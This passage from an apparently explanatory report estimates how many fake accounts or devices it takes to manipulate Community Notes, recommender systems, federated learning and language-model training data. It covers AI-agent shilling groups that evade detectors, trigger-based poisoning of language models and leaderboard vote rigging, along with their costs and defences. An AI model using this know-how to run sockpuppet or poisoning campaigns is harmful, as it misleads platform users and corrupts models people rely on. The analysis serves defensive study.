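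Even when nobody cheated, the system failed to publish roughly 30% to 40% of the good notes. In a smaller test in which every rater rated every note, it missed only 1.3%. The two tests differed in other ways, but a shortage of ratings probably explains much of the gap. The same shortage makes individual notes easier to manipulate.

### Getting a single note published

Selvam and colleagues studied the smaller goal of raising one note's score above 0.40. They calculated the effect of adding ratings to X's real ratings up to January 2025, without manipulating any notes on the live site. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at xAI, X's parent company.

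A rater's position depends only on how they have rated earlier notes, so an attacker can choose it. In a simulation, 100 fake accounts rated 100 existing notes each and ended up with positions spread between −0.4 and +0.4, which covers much of the political range. If these accounts then all rate one note as helpful, their ratings count as agreement among people who normally disagree.

The researchers estimated the smallest number of additional ratings that would lift each note over the threshold. They considered only notes less than two weeks old, because X locks a note's status after that. The table shows the share of notes that needed fewer than ten.

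| Notes with a quality score below | False accounts between −0.4 and +0.4 | False accounts between −1 and +1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The study's headline figure, that up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes are vulnerable, comes from the last column. It assumes that the attacker's accounts can reach positions as extreme as those of any real rater, which the simulated accounts did not do, so the 7.0% figure is better supported. In either case, nearly all the vulnerable notes in the lower half are in the second-lowest quarter, where the figures imply that between 14% and 20% of notes were vulnerable, compared with 1% or less in the lowest quarter.

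A note's score measures agreement across the political divide, so an accurate note that one side dislikes can score badly. The attack could help such a note as easily as a misleading one.

The researchers also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. For each note, the program in effect draws a straight line through a chart with raters' positions along the bottom and their ratings up the side. The line's height at position 0, the political centre, determines the quality score. If all the existing raters are near −0.5 and like the note, one negative rating from somebody at −1 pulls down the left end of the line and tilts it upwards to the right, so it is higher at the centre. *Needs More Ratings* (2026), which proposes a different rule for publishing notes, says that nobody has formally described what this kind of ranking guarantees.

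Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note with ten accounts costs $30.50. Each account needs a phone number from a trusted carrier, at about $3 a month, and each rating takes ten seconds of labour, worth about 5 cents. The estimate is too low for an attacker who has no accounts yet. Accounts must be at least six months old, so ten phone plans could cost $180 before the attack began, and giving each account a history of 100 ratings would add $50. But an operator could reuse the accounts, and even $230 is a small sum for an organised campaign.

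### Ten accounts or a fifth of all raters

These results seem to disagree by a factor of tens of thousands. X's data from June 2025 included 1,153,498 raters, so an operator would need to add about 288,000 accounts to make up 20% of the total. Selvam and colleagues found that fewer than ten accounts were enough for many notes.

Much of the difference disappears when the attacks are compared by false ratings per note. Notes in the simulation averaged 92 ratings each, so if 20% of raters were dishonest, an average targeted note received about 18 false ratings, which is not far from ten. But the simulated raters, like real ones, each rated only a small fraction of the notes, so it took 2,150 dishonest raters to put 18 false ratings on each target. An attacker who wants a single note published can have every account rate it.

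Suppressing a whole class of notes is harder than moving notes that are already near the threshold, because the attacker must also bring down those with scores far above it. Many of the notes that needed fewer than ten ratings were already fairly close. Whether the attacker wants to raise or lower a score matters less. Selvam and colleagues calculated that a handful of ratings could also push many published notes back below the threshold.

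In principle, an operator could reuse a few hundred accounts on all the targeted notes instead of creating 288,000. X has two safeguards that make this harder. It looks for groups of accounts with suspiciously similar ratings and, according to Social Media Today, treats a coordinated group's ratings as if they came from one user. It also checks what a note's score would be without the most active 0.1% of raters, which is about 1,150 people. A small botnet that rated thousands of notes could fall entirely within that 0.1%. Both safeguards are less useful against accounts that attack only one note.

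A small botnet can sway a single note more effectively than a large crowd can. Ten thousand supporters of one party would have to win over some of their opponents, but a botnet operator can create accounts that look like opponents.

### Rating history and the sampling defence

A history requirement delays an attacker, since each new account must wait six months and rate enough notes to establish a position. But that history then gives the account more influence than a new one, because the system treats it as representing a particular point of view. X also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the political range before it publishes a note. This stops a one-sided crowd, but an attacker whose accounts are spread across the range meets the requirement automatically.

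X therefore added a defence that does not depend on the accounts' past behaviour. Contributors can normally rate any note, so an operator can send every account to the same one. X also asks contributors for ratings, through notifications and a special feed, and the operator cannot choose which accounts X will ask. The new defence calculates a second score from these requested ratings alone. If this score differs too much from the score based on all ratings, X does not publish the note.

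Selvam and colleagues use their cost model to estimate that if X sampled 1% of contributors, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts. The ten accounts in their example would become 1,000, and the cost would rise from about $30 to $3,000. X was already using the defence when the study appeared, but the researchers do not report how many manipulated notes it has stopped or how many good ones it has held back.

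Sampling works because ten accounts are a tiny share of more than a million raters, so X would rarely ask any of them about the targeted note. It would not help against Truong and colleagues' attack, because if 20% of all contributors were dishonest, about 20% of those in a random sample would be too. The defence can only prevent notes from appearing, so a good note that false ratings have already pushed below the threshold stays hidden even if the sample gives it a better score.

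In the live system, a published note attracts more ratings, so a bad one may soon lose its status unless the attacker keeps adding false ratings. But *Needs More Ratings* reports that in late 2025 X introduced a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings. Fewer honest ratings usually mean an attacker needs fewer false ones, although the sampling defence may offset this. Both studies used data from before the change.

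X has a good reason to accept notes with fewer ratings. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that only 8.9% of notes by human writers and 18.0% of those by AI writers reached helpful status between September 2025 and March 2026. Most notes never received enough ratings for a decision. Stricter requirements would protect the system from fake raters but leave even more misleading posts uncorrected.

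### Fake profiles in recommender systems

An attacker who targets a recommender system usually wants it to recommend one product or film to as many people as possible. Researchers call this a "shilling attack", after the shills who pose as satisfied customers. Each fake account gives the target a high rating and also rates some other items, called fillers. Like an account's earlier ratings in Community Notes, the fillers make the account's ratings resemble those of real users whose recommendations the attacker wants to change.

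*Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) introduced two simple versions. In the "random" attack, the filler ratings are random numbers around the site-wide average rating. In the "average" attack, they are close to each item's own average, which requires more knowledge of the site. Later attackers also rated very popular items, so that each fake account had something in common with many real users. Fake profiles made in these ways tend to resemble one another, so later research concentrated on making them more varied.

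In *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4o-mini to simulate fake users. The model generated a persona that would plausibly like the target item, then chose and rated other items to match that persona. The researchers tested the attack on Amazon ratings of books, car accessories and pet supplies, with fake accounts numbering 5% of the real ones.

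The main measure of success is the *hit rate*, the share of real users whose list of recommendations contains the target. On the books data, with a standard matrix factorisation system and lists of ten items, the AI-written profiles achieved a hit rate of 18.9%, compared with 10.0% for the random attack from 2004. The random attack raised the target's predicted rating by 0.65 points, almost as much as the 0.74 points achieved by the AI-written profiles. Realistic personalities helped on this data, but simple false ratings had much of the same effect. On the pet supplies data, one of the older attacks had a higher hit rate than the AI-written profiles, 11.6% against 9.3%.

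The attack was much weaker against systems that also used the text of reviews. Even with AI-written reviews designed to help the target, the hit rate for books was about 1%. Those systems differed in other ways too, so their use of text may not be the only reason the attack was weaker.

### How large the attacks were

In *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (2025), Qiao, Chen and colleagues used fewer fake accounts, equal to 1% of the real ones. They generated the profiles with a diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into realistic data, and tested them on film ratings from MovieLens and data from Douban, a Chinese review site. The datasets are small, so these percentages amount to few accounts.

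| Dataset | Real users | False accounts | Average real ratings or interactions per item | Hit rate after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 3,441 | 172 | 12 | 18.9% (top 10) |
| Amazon car accessories | 2,700 | 135 | 9 | 6.2% (top 10) |
| Amazon pet supplies | 880 | 44 | 11 | 9.3% (top 10) |
| MovieLens-100K | 942 | 9 | 38 | 2.2% (top 50) |
| MovieLens-1M | 6,038 | 60 | 163 | 0.3% (top 50) |
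| Douban | 2,848 | 28 | 23 | 0.3% (top 50) |

The first three rows come from Gu and colleagues' tests on matrix factorisation. The others concern unpopular targets and come from Qiao and colleagues' tests on LightGCN, a system that uses the network of links between users and items. Without an attack, the hit rates in those three rows were 1.0%, 0.02% and 0.01%.

The percentage of false accounts is a poor measure of these attacks' strength. In the books test, an average item had about 12 real ratings, and the attacker added 172 false ones. The false accounts were about 5% of all users but supplied about 94% of the ratings for an average target. An item with 12 ratings would be just as easy to overwhelm on a site with 100 million users, where 172 accounts would be a negligible share. The number of accounts needed to get that item recommended to many different kinds of users is less clear, because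 these studies always set the attack size as a percentage and used datasets of a few thousand people.

The effect also depended on the recommender. On MovieLens-100K, the same nine accounts raised the hit rate from 0.6% to 2.1% in one system, but only from 3.4% to 3.7% in another.

### Groups of AI agents

In those experiments, the attackers generated a set of profiles and injected them. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested a group of AI agents that adapted during the attack. A language model coordinated the agents. It tracked changes in the target's ranking in the recommendations that the false accounts received and gave the agents new tasks in each round. Some agents promoted the target, while others rated ordinary items or did nothing.

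The number of false accounts ranged from 0.5% to 3.0% of the user population. The table gives hit rates for unpopular targets in a list of ten.

| Dataset | No attack | Best earlier attack | Group of AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 0.18% | 1.36% | 4.00% |
| MovieLens-1M | 0.09% | 0.88% | 2.26% |
| Netflix Prize | 0.06% | 0.63% | 1.82% |
| Amazon reviews | 0.04% | 0.58% | 1.61% |

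Coordination made the attack roughly three times as effective as the best earlier method. But even in the most successful case, the target appeared in the top ten for only 4% of real users, though that could still be valuable for an unknown product. Larger groups did better throughout the range the researchers tested, so extra accounts did not stop helping at 3%.

The agents typically got the target into the top ten in about 24 minutes, and they did not need to train a special model first. The attack also did not depend on an advanced language model. The hit rate was 2.2% with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, compared with 4.2% with Claude Opus 4.5.

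Nguyen and colleagues tested five fake-user detectors on the MovieLens-100K data. The detectors caught between 62% and 92% of the accounts from an older automated attack, but only 30% to 35% of the AI agents. They also misclassified most of the real users. One detector's published accuracy, precision and recall imply that it flagged about 58% of real accounts and 35% of fake ones, so reversing its verdicts would have made it more accurate. These results are a reason to doubt detectors built for older attacks, but they don't show that a detector trained on examples of the AI-agent attack would fail.

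### Obscure and popular items

Gu and colleagues found that obscure items were easier to promote. After the attack, targets from the least popular fifth of the catalogue appeared in more people's recommendations than targets chosen at random. They attribute this to these items having few real ratings, which also makes an obscure film's average score easy to change. Users who had rated few items were also more vulnerable, because the system had little data on their tastes.

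Qiao and colleagues say the opposite, that unpopular items are harder to promote. On MovieLens-100K, popular targets reached a hit rate of 16.7% in a list of 50, whereas unpopular ones reached between 2.1% and 3.9%, depending on the recommender. But popular items appear in many lists before any attack, and the results for them do not include a hit rate from before the attack. Three quite different attacks all gave hit rates between 16.2% and 16.7%, which suggests that the items' existing popularity accounted for much of the hit rate.

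For unpopular items, the gains were large in relative terms but small in absolute terms. In one MovieLens-1M test, the hit rate rose about 20-fold, from 0.04% to 0.83%, but more than 99% of users still did not see the item. It is easy for an attacker to make an unknown item somewhat visible, but much harder to make it as visible as a bestseller.

The type of recommender probably explains part of the disagreement. Gu and colleagues' main systems predicted star ratings. If an obscure book has a dozen honest ratings and 172 fake perfect ones, its predicted rating may be high for almost everybody. Qiao and colleagues' systems learned only which items each person had used. An obscure item needs connections to things a real user likes to reach that user's list, and a few fake accounts can create only a limited number of these connections. Neither team tested this explanation.

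### What offline tests leave out

All three recommender studies used stored data, so they could not measure how users would respond to the manipulated recommendations. The researchers added false profiles, trained the system on the result and examined its recommendations. On a live site, users' responses to those recommendations would become new training data. People might ignore a product the attacker had promoted or give it one star, and the system would learn from that. If they liked it, their purchases could keep it in the rankings even after the site had removed every false account.

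Gu and colleagues acknowledge that a stored dataset does not record which items the site would have shown a new account. Their false users had to choose from the items shown to them, so the researchers approximated the site's selection by showing popular items more often.

The researchers also made assumptions about what the attacker knows. Qiao and colleagues gave their attacker a random quarter of the site's data. X publishes its ratings, but many large recommender services keep theirs private. Nguyen and colleagues' agents needed only the recommendations shown to their own accounts, a more realistic assumption.

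Qiao and colleagues note that commercial services often use these methods in an early stage that narrows a huge catalogue to a shortlist. A promoted item might reach the shortlist and then lose to better candidates in a later stage, which the experiments did not include. An attacker would also have to pay for accounts and, on sites that accept reviews only from customers, for the products. Buying a $10 book through 172 fake accounts would cost $1,720 before any refunds or royalties, probably far more than the AI-written profiles.

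## Fake devices in federated learning

In federated learning, phones train a model and send back changes to it as a long list of numbers. Unless the server limits the size of these numbers, an attacker can make them as large as they like, whereas a fake account on a ratings site can give a film at most five stars. Estimates of the share of devices an attacker needs therefore range from one in ten thousand to more than half.

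### How a round works

In each round, the server sends the current model to a random sample of the available devices. Each device trains its copy and returns an update, which is the difference between the trained copy and the model it received. The server adds the average of the updates to the model and begins the next round with a new sample. Devices that report holding more data get more weight in the average, so an attacker can gain influence by exaggerating the amount.

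If an attacker controls a share *M* of the devices and the server picks *n* devices each round, an average of *n* × *M* of them belong to the attacker. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *M*)^*n*.

| Attacker's share of devices | Average number in a round of 50 | Rounds of 50 with at least one | Average number in a round of 5,000 | Rounds of 5,000 with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
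| 0.01% | 0.005 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 4.9% | 5 | 99.3% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 39% | 50 | nearly all |
| 10% | 5 | 99.5% | 500 | nearly all |

An attacker with 0.1% of the devices takes part in about one round in 20 if the server picks 50 devices per round, but in almost every round if it picks 5,000. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) says that real systems may pick as many as 5,000, although its experiments used 25 or 50.

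One fake device can be enough to reverse the honest devices' change to the model if the server takes a plain average of the updates. Suppose 49 of the 50 phones in a round are honest, and each would raise one of the model's parameters by 0.02. If the attacker's phone sends −1.98, the average becomes (49 × 0.02 − 1.98) / 50 = −0.02. If the server instead shrinks every update to at most 0.02 in size, the attacker's phone can only reduce the average from 0.02 to 0.0192. The attacker would then need 25 of the 50 phones to cancel the honest change.

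### Attackers with a realistic share of phones

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, objected that earlier studies had given attackers far too many devices. Studies of the leading attacks assumed that the attacker controlled up to 25% of participants. Google's Gboard keyboard had about a billion installations, so 25% would be about 250 million phones.

The researchers considered two kinds of attacker. One changes the data on a phone and lets the app train on it as usual, and might realistically control up to 0.1% of devices. The other breaks into the phone's software and sends whatever update it likes, which is harder, so they assumed it controls only 0.01%. For Gboard, 0.01% of installations is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million to buy at about $25 each. The attacker could hijack other people's phones instead, but would still have to avoid detection and pay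 engineers to keep up with changes to the app. The researchers pointed out that engineers with that much access could make money more directly, for example through bank fraud.

They tested both attackers on three tasks. The table shows the models' accuracy when the server took a plain average.

| Task | Simulated devices | No attack | False data on 0.1% of devices | False updates from 0.01% of devices |
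|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwriting (FEMNIST) | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Recognising photographs (CIFAR10) | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Classifying shoppers (Purchase) | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

(A later section of the paper gives different losses for handwriting, about 5 points from false data and 2 from false updates. Also, 0.01% of 1,000 devices is a tenth of a device, so the researchers presumably set the attacker's chance of selection directly.)

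Shejwalkar and colleagues call plain averaging "highly robust" based on these results. That seems too generous, since a loss of nine or ten points would be serious for a commercial product. Elsewhere in the paper, they argue that a smaller fall, from 85% to between 78% and 82%, could give a competitor an advantage.

The accuracy measure also favours the server, because it is the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. When the server took a plain average of the updates, the attacker's updates were so large that the model stopped learning as soon as the server picked one compromised device. Over 500 rounds of 50 devices, an attacker controlling 0.01% of devices has a 92% chance of being picked at least once. The 73.4% accuracy for handwriting may therefore largely reflect how far the model got before the server first picked a compromised device. A developer could restore a saved copy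 of the model, but the attack could happen again. If the server picked 5,000 devices per round, the attacker would probably take part within the first two rounds.

Their evidence for simple defences is much stronger. With a limit on the size of each update, neither attacker, at its realistic share of devices, reduced accuracy by more than about one point. Even attackers with 1% of devices usually reduced it by less than a point. The researchers also ran one test for 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of devices sending false updates, to see whether slow poisoning would eventually work. The size limit kept the loss below 5 points. Two other rules, which are more complicated and discard the most unusual updates or values before averaging, prevented any loss.

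### Fake clients

All of this assumes that each of the attacker's devices is a real phone. Cao and Gong (2022) argued in *MPAF* that an attacker could instead run many copies of software that imitates a phone on one computer. These fake clients have no real data, so the attacker knows only the current model, which the server sends to every participant.

Their attack needs nothing else. The attacker chooses a useless model *w*′, such as one with random parameters, and each fake client sends the update

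*λ* × (*w*′ − *w*),

where *w* is the current model and *λ* is a number that makes the update larger. All the fake clients pull towards the same useless model in every round. Pure random noise did much less damage against the stronger defences, probably because its effects in different rounds partly cancelled out.

In a simulation with 1,000 honest clients, ten fake ones reduced the model to guessing when the server simply averaged the clients' updates. With 100 fake clients, the attack lowered accuracy on the shopping data by 32% even though the server used a *trimmed mean*, which discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. With 250, accuracy fell by 49%. These results were about the same whether the server picked 1% of clients per round or all of them, because fake clients made up the same share of each round on average.

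A limit on update size helped less than it had in the earlier study. On a clothing-image task, the model reached 85% accuracy without an attack but at best 68% under attack, even with both a size limit and a trimmed mean. A lower limit weakened the attack further but also shrank honest updates, which made the model worse. The fake clients numbered 100 among 1,100, or 9%, which is hundreds of times the share Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for false updates, so these results don't contradict theirs.

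*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) compares the costs of fake and compromised devices. It assumes that an attacker can buy control of hijacked devices for $1 each, but that only one in a hundred has the right app and real data on it. A compromised client therefore costs $100 and a fake one $1. The next table shows the results for attackers with 20% of all clients, on the photograph task with about 1,000 clients and a server that used the median of the updates.

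| Attacker's clients | Cost | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake | $251 | 32.8% |
| 1 compromised and 249 fake | $250 | 13.3% |
| 5 compromised and 244 fake | $500 | 11.5% |
| 200 compromised | $20,000 | 10.6% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, and in a similar setup used by Shejwalkar and colleagues, a model trained with the median reached 84.2% accuracy without an attack. The mixed attackers used the photographs on their few compromised devices to generate similar ones, which let them estimate honest updates and design false ones that the median would not neutralise. One real device was worth far more than its price because it supplied information that the fake clients lacked.

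Much of the dispute is about whether fake clients can join. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume they can't, and say a company with millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before it uses federated learning. Mozaffari and colleagues accept that services such as Gboard and Apple's Siri can keep out large numbers of fake clients, but think apps built on other companies' software may be unable to.

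### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments have not settled the matter, because they rarely combine a large population of devices with a small attacker. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, report an attack that outperforms earlier ones. By default, however, the attacker controlled 20 of the 50 original clients and gave each of them five Sybils. That made 120 of 150 participants, or 80%, a share large enough for simpler attacks to work. Even their smallest attack used 12 of 60 participants, or 20%.

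*XFED* (2026) used a more realistic population of 10,000 clients, of which the server picked 1% per round. The attack did more damage as the attacker's share rose from 1% to 30%, and it was particularly effective against a plain average. But even the lowest share, 1%, is 100 times what Shejwalkar and colleagues allowed for false updates.

Those experiments mostly concern overall damage or a single wrong label. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoors instead, and criticised earlier work for assuming that a fixed number of attackers takes part in every round. If a server picks 10 of 100 clients at random each round, an attacker who wants to control at least four of those 10 in 99% of rounds must control about 70 of the 100.

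They therefore let the server pick clients at random, limited the attacker to between 1% and 10% of them, and barred it from enlarging its updates. They also varied the clients' data, computing power and connections. Under these conditions, several backdoors that had worked almost everywhere in idealised tests became weak or unstable. One succeeded on the shopping data at one attacker share, but only while the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed, which a developer would notice. Adding more attackers sometimes made a backdoor less successful. But several attacks still worked well on text and photographs, so random selection reduces the risk without removing it. The experiment had only 100 clients, so 1% was a single device, and the results can't show how a backdoor would fare among millions.

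### Discounting updates that look alike

A server could also look for signs that one person controls many devices. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) begins by showing how few Sybils, or clients controlled by one attacker, a targeted attack can require. Ten honest clients trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, and each had examples of only one digit. The attacker's clients had 1s labelled as 7s. With one such client, the model misread 35.9% of 1s as 7s, and with two it misread 96.2%. Accuracy on the other digits fell by less than two points. Two Sybils were enough because they had to outweigh only the one honest client with examples of 1s, not all ten.

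The FoolsGold defence assumes that Sybils with a common goal will send more similar updates than honest devices, whose owners have different data. Updates from a single round vary too much to compare reliably, so the server keeps a running total of each device's updates and compares the directions of these totals. The more similar a device's total is to its closest match, the less weight the server gives its updates. FoolsGold works without an estimate of the number of attackers, and it stopped an attack by 990 Sybils against ten honest devices. It worked worst against a lone attacker, because no other device was sending similar malicious updates.

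Sybils that know about the defence can make themselves look less alike, but they then have less influence. If they send false updates only a quarter of the time, the attacker needs four Sybils for every honest client whose data opposes the attack. Fung and colleagues estimated, from a test with two Sybils on the digit task, that one strict setting of the defence would raise this to at least ten. Because the ratio counts only opposing clients, the attacker in the example would still need at least ten Sybils, not a hundred, against all ten honest clients.

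*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) compared FoolsGold with other defences. Ten simulated hospitals trained a model on real patient records to predict which patients would die in hospital. The Sybils also trained on real records, but with the outcomes reversed. Each score below is the chance that the model rates a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

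| Defence | 5 Sybils (33% of participants) | 10 Sybils (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Limit on update size | 0.737 | 0.202 |
| Median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.879 | 0.191 |
| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Identity check, then plain average | 0.872 | 0.873 |

The size limit was useless because the false updates were no larger than honest ones. The median and trimmed mean worked until the Sybils made up half of the participants, then failed badly. FoolsGold worked in both cases, but it failed when five Sybils sent random updates that differed from one another. The honest hospitals' updates were then more alike than the Sybils' updates, so FoolsGold discounted the hospitals and the score fell to 0.464. The median worked against that attack.

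FoolsGold also conflicts with privacy because it has to inspect each device's updates. Some systems prevent this with *secure aggregation*, a form of encryption that lets the server see only the total of all the updates.

### Attestation and limits on update size

The identity check in the hospital experiment rejected every Sybil because it accepted updates only from institutions that a trusted authority had approved. However, it could not stop an approved hospital from cheating. When the two largest hospitals reversed their own data, the average score fell to 0.411. With both the identity check and the median, the score stayed at 0.893, because the check kept the attacker in the minority, which the median requires to work.

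Phones have no licensing authority, but *device attestation* can play a similar role. The phone's hardware or operating system signs a message confirming that the device and its software are genuine, and a server can require this message before it accepts an update. This should exclude most fake clients that run on an ordinary computer, and phones whose owners have tampered with the software. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which a protected part of the processor also records the training and sends the server a signed report, so that a device can't simply make up an update.

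Attestation changes what the attacker has to buy. To control a share *s* of all devices when there are *N* honest users, an attacker must add *N* × *s* / (1 − *s*) devices. The next table uses the two prices from the earlier studies, $1 for a fake client on a hijacked device and $25 for a real phone.

| Honest users | Devices needed for a 10% share | Cost with fake clients | Cost with real phones |
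|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,111 | $1,100 | $28,000 |
| 1 million | 111,111 | $111,000 | $2.8 million |
| 1 billion | 111 million | $111 million | $2.8 billion |

An attack on a small app that accepts fake clients therefore takes few resources, while almost no one could carry out the same attack on Gboard. If the server used a plain average and no attestation, the attacker would need far fewer devices, because a single oversized update can ruin a round. Limiting the size of each update prevents this and is easy to add, because it takes hardly more computation than a plain average.

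It isn't clear how many real systems have these protections. Of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list, only three offer an averaging method designed to resist poisoning. But twelve support differential privacy, which usually involves shrinking large updates and so may also limit an attacker.

Neither attestation nor a size limit checks whether the data on a phone is true, but false data alone is a weak way to damage the whole model. On the handwriting and photograph tasks, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that false data on up to 1% of devices did negligible damage, even when each of those devices held 1,000 times as much data as an average user's device.

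A targeted change, by contrast, could be made with real phones running the genuine app. The two Sybils that made a model misread the digit 1 used ordinary training on mislabelled pictures, which such phones could also have done. Suppose a keyboard app has a million users, only 100 of them ever type a certain place name, and the model learns as simply as the digit classifier did. Slightly more than 100 phones loaded with false text, costing about $2,500 in total, might then be enough to change which word the keyboard suggests next.

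## What determines how many accounts an attacker needs

Known ways of manipulating a crowd-sourced model require anywhere from one account to more than 100 million phones. The costs for comments in the table below assume 10 cents per account, the average price of verifying a fake account on X according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025).

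| Goal | Contributions needed | Share of the data | Accounts implied | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a rare character in a résumé trigger a job label | under 125 résumés | under 0.5% | under 125 | not estimated | Trained model |
| Make a language model write gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents | 0.00016% of the largest training set | 1 | not estimated | Trained models |
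| Get 250 comments into training data | 6,300 posted | not estimated | 100 | $10 | Simulated posting and filtering |
| Make a model favour one company, before instruction tuning | 260,000 comments posted, 10,400 included | 0.001% | 4,100 | $410 | Trained model and simulated filtering |
| Make an image model misidentify one picture | 1,000 images | 0.00025% | none, only expired domains | $60 a year buys 41,000 images | Trained model |
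| Add false vaccine claims to a model's output | 2,000 articles | 0.001% | none, if the operator owns the websites | $5 for the text | Trained model |
| Make a chatbot choose fake news in a multiple-choice test | 100 ratings | 1% | 1 to 100 | not estimated | Trained model |
| Raise a chatbot from fifth to first on Chatbot Arena | 3,127 votes in 206,000 interactions | 6% of the chatbot's votes | 2,060 | $646 to $2,500 | Simulation with real votes |
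| Get one borderline Community Note published | up to 10 ratings | varies by note | 10 | $30 to $230 | Calculation from real ratings |
| Suppress nearly all notes from one political side | about 18 ratings per note | 20% of raters | 288,000 | not estimated | Simulation |
| Get an obscure book into 19% of top-ten lists | 172 profiles | 94% of the book's ratings | 172 | $1,720 if each account must buy the book | Trained recommender |
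| Make a digit classifier read 1s as 7s | updates from 2 devices | 17% of devices | 2 | not estimated | Trained model |
| Degrade a keyboard model with a billion users, if that takes 10% of devices | updates from 111 million phones | 10% | 111 million | $2.8 billion | Calculation |
| Make a search engine's AI repeat a false story | possibly one post | no training involved | possibly 1 | almost nothing | Field |

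The attacker's share of the data doesn't reliably indicate how many accounts the attack needs. In the digit experiment, two false devices made up 17% of the participants, while supplying 0.001% of a language model's training text can take thousands of accounts. Only the last row describes a real-world case, and it concerns retrieval. Most of the other results assume that the attacker's contributions reach the model and that nobody removes the accounts first.

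### Estimating the number of accounts

For an attack through a website, the number of accounts is roughly

accounts = *R* / (*p* × *q*),

where *R* is the number of contributions that the model must train on, *p* is the inclusion probability, and *q* is the number of contributions an average account makes before the site removes it.

On pages that take comments, *p* was about 4% in the simulation by Graf and colleagues, so an attacker would have to post about 6,300 comments to get 250 into the training data. A hundred accounts could do this with 63 comments each. One in seven of the 46,000 followers of the Reddit group that posts false stories could also do it by posting once each.

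The 63 comments per account is only an example. If a site has a 10% chance of removing an account after each comment, the average account posts ten comments, and the operator needs 630 accounts. Comment length also matters, because the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. The next table shows how many accounts an operator would need to match either the number of those documents or their total amount of text.

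| Comments per account before removal | 250 comments of any length | The same amount of text, in 150-token comments | The same amount of text, in 50-token comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,300 | 70,000 | 210,000 |
| 10 | 630 | 7,000 | 21,000 |
| 63 | 100 | 1,100 | 3,300 |
| 630 | 10 | 110 | 330 |

These figures assume that an account's comments stay online after the site bans the account. If the site deleted them instead, only the comments that a crawler had already saved would enter the dataset. But account bans have no effect on pages where people can post without an account.

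The estimate is therefore uncertain by a factor of thousands, mostly because nobody has measured *q* for this kind of attack. A website can change *q* and part of *p*, while the rest depends on the model and the attacker's goal.

### The goal

An attacker needs fewer contributions to teach a model a simple behaviour than a complex one. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to make a language model treat arbitrary words as negative. But 2,500 poisoned documents almost never made an agent run an attacker's program. Changing many things at once also requires a larger attack than changing one, as the two attacks on Community Notes in the table show.

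Whether the attacker wants to promote something or damage it matters less. In the leaderboard simulation by Huang and colleagues, lowering GPT-4o mini from fourth place to fifth took 163 false votes, while raising it to third took 1,236. GPT-4o, which was third, was easier to raise than to lower. Moving it up one place took 903 votes, and moving it down one took 3,125.

### Honest data and the lethal dose conjecture

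An attacker usually has to outweigh the honest data about the target, and there is a theory of how much poison that takes. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, considered a classifier that must give the right label to one particular input. Let *n* be the smallest number of clean examples from which the best possible learning method can usually get that label right. If the training set has *N* examples, the conjecture is that

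the most poisoned examples that any defence can tolerate = Θ(*N* / *n*).

Θ means "proportional to, give or take a constant factor". If a training set has a million examples and a label takes 1,000 examples to learn, the lethal dose would be on the order of 1,000 poisoned examples, or 0.1% of the data.

The intuition comes from random sampling. If 1,000 of the million examples are poisoned, a random draw of 1,000 contains one poisoned example on average and has only a 37% chance of containing none. A method that needs 1,000 examples to learn the task will usually learn from some poison. If ten examples were enough, it would almost always learn from clean data.

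Wang and colleagues proved the relationship for three simplified tasks:

- In the easiest, the examples are already sorted into *k* groups, and the learner only has to match each group with its name. This takes at least about *k* clean examples, and poisoning about 1/*k* of the data defeats any defence.
- In the hardest, there are *m* unrelated inputs, and the learner has to memorise a label for each one. This takes about *m* clean examples, and the lethal share is about 1/*m*.
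- In the third, each of *k* classes forms a round cloud of points. The learner needs about *k*/*Δ* clean examples and the attacker needs about *Δ*/*k* of the data, where *Δ* is small if the input is almost equally close to two classes.

They also give a more general argument. Suppose the right label differs between two possible worlds, and let *δ* be the largest difference in any event's probability between them. Telling the worlds apart takes at least about 1/*δ* clean examples. An attacker who can change a fraction *δ* of the data can make one world's data look exactly like the other's, so no learning method can distinguish them.

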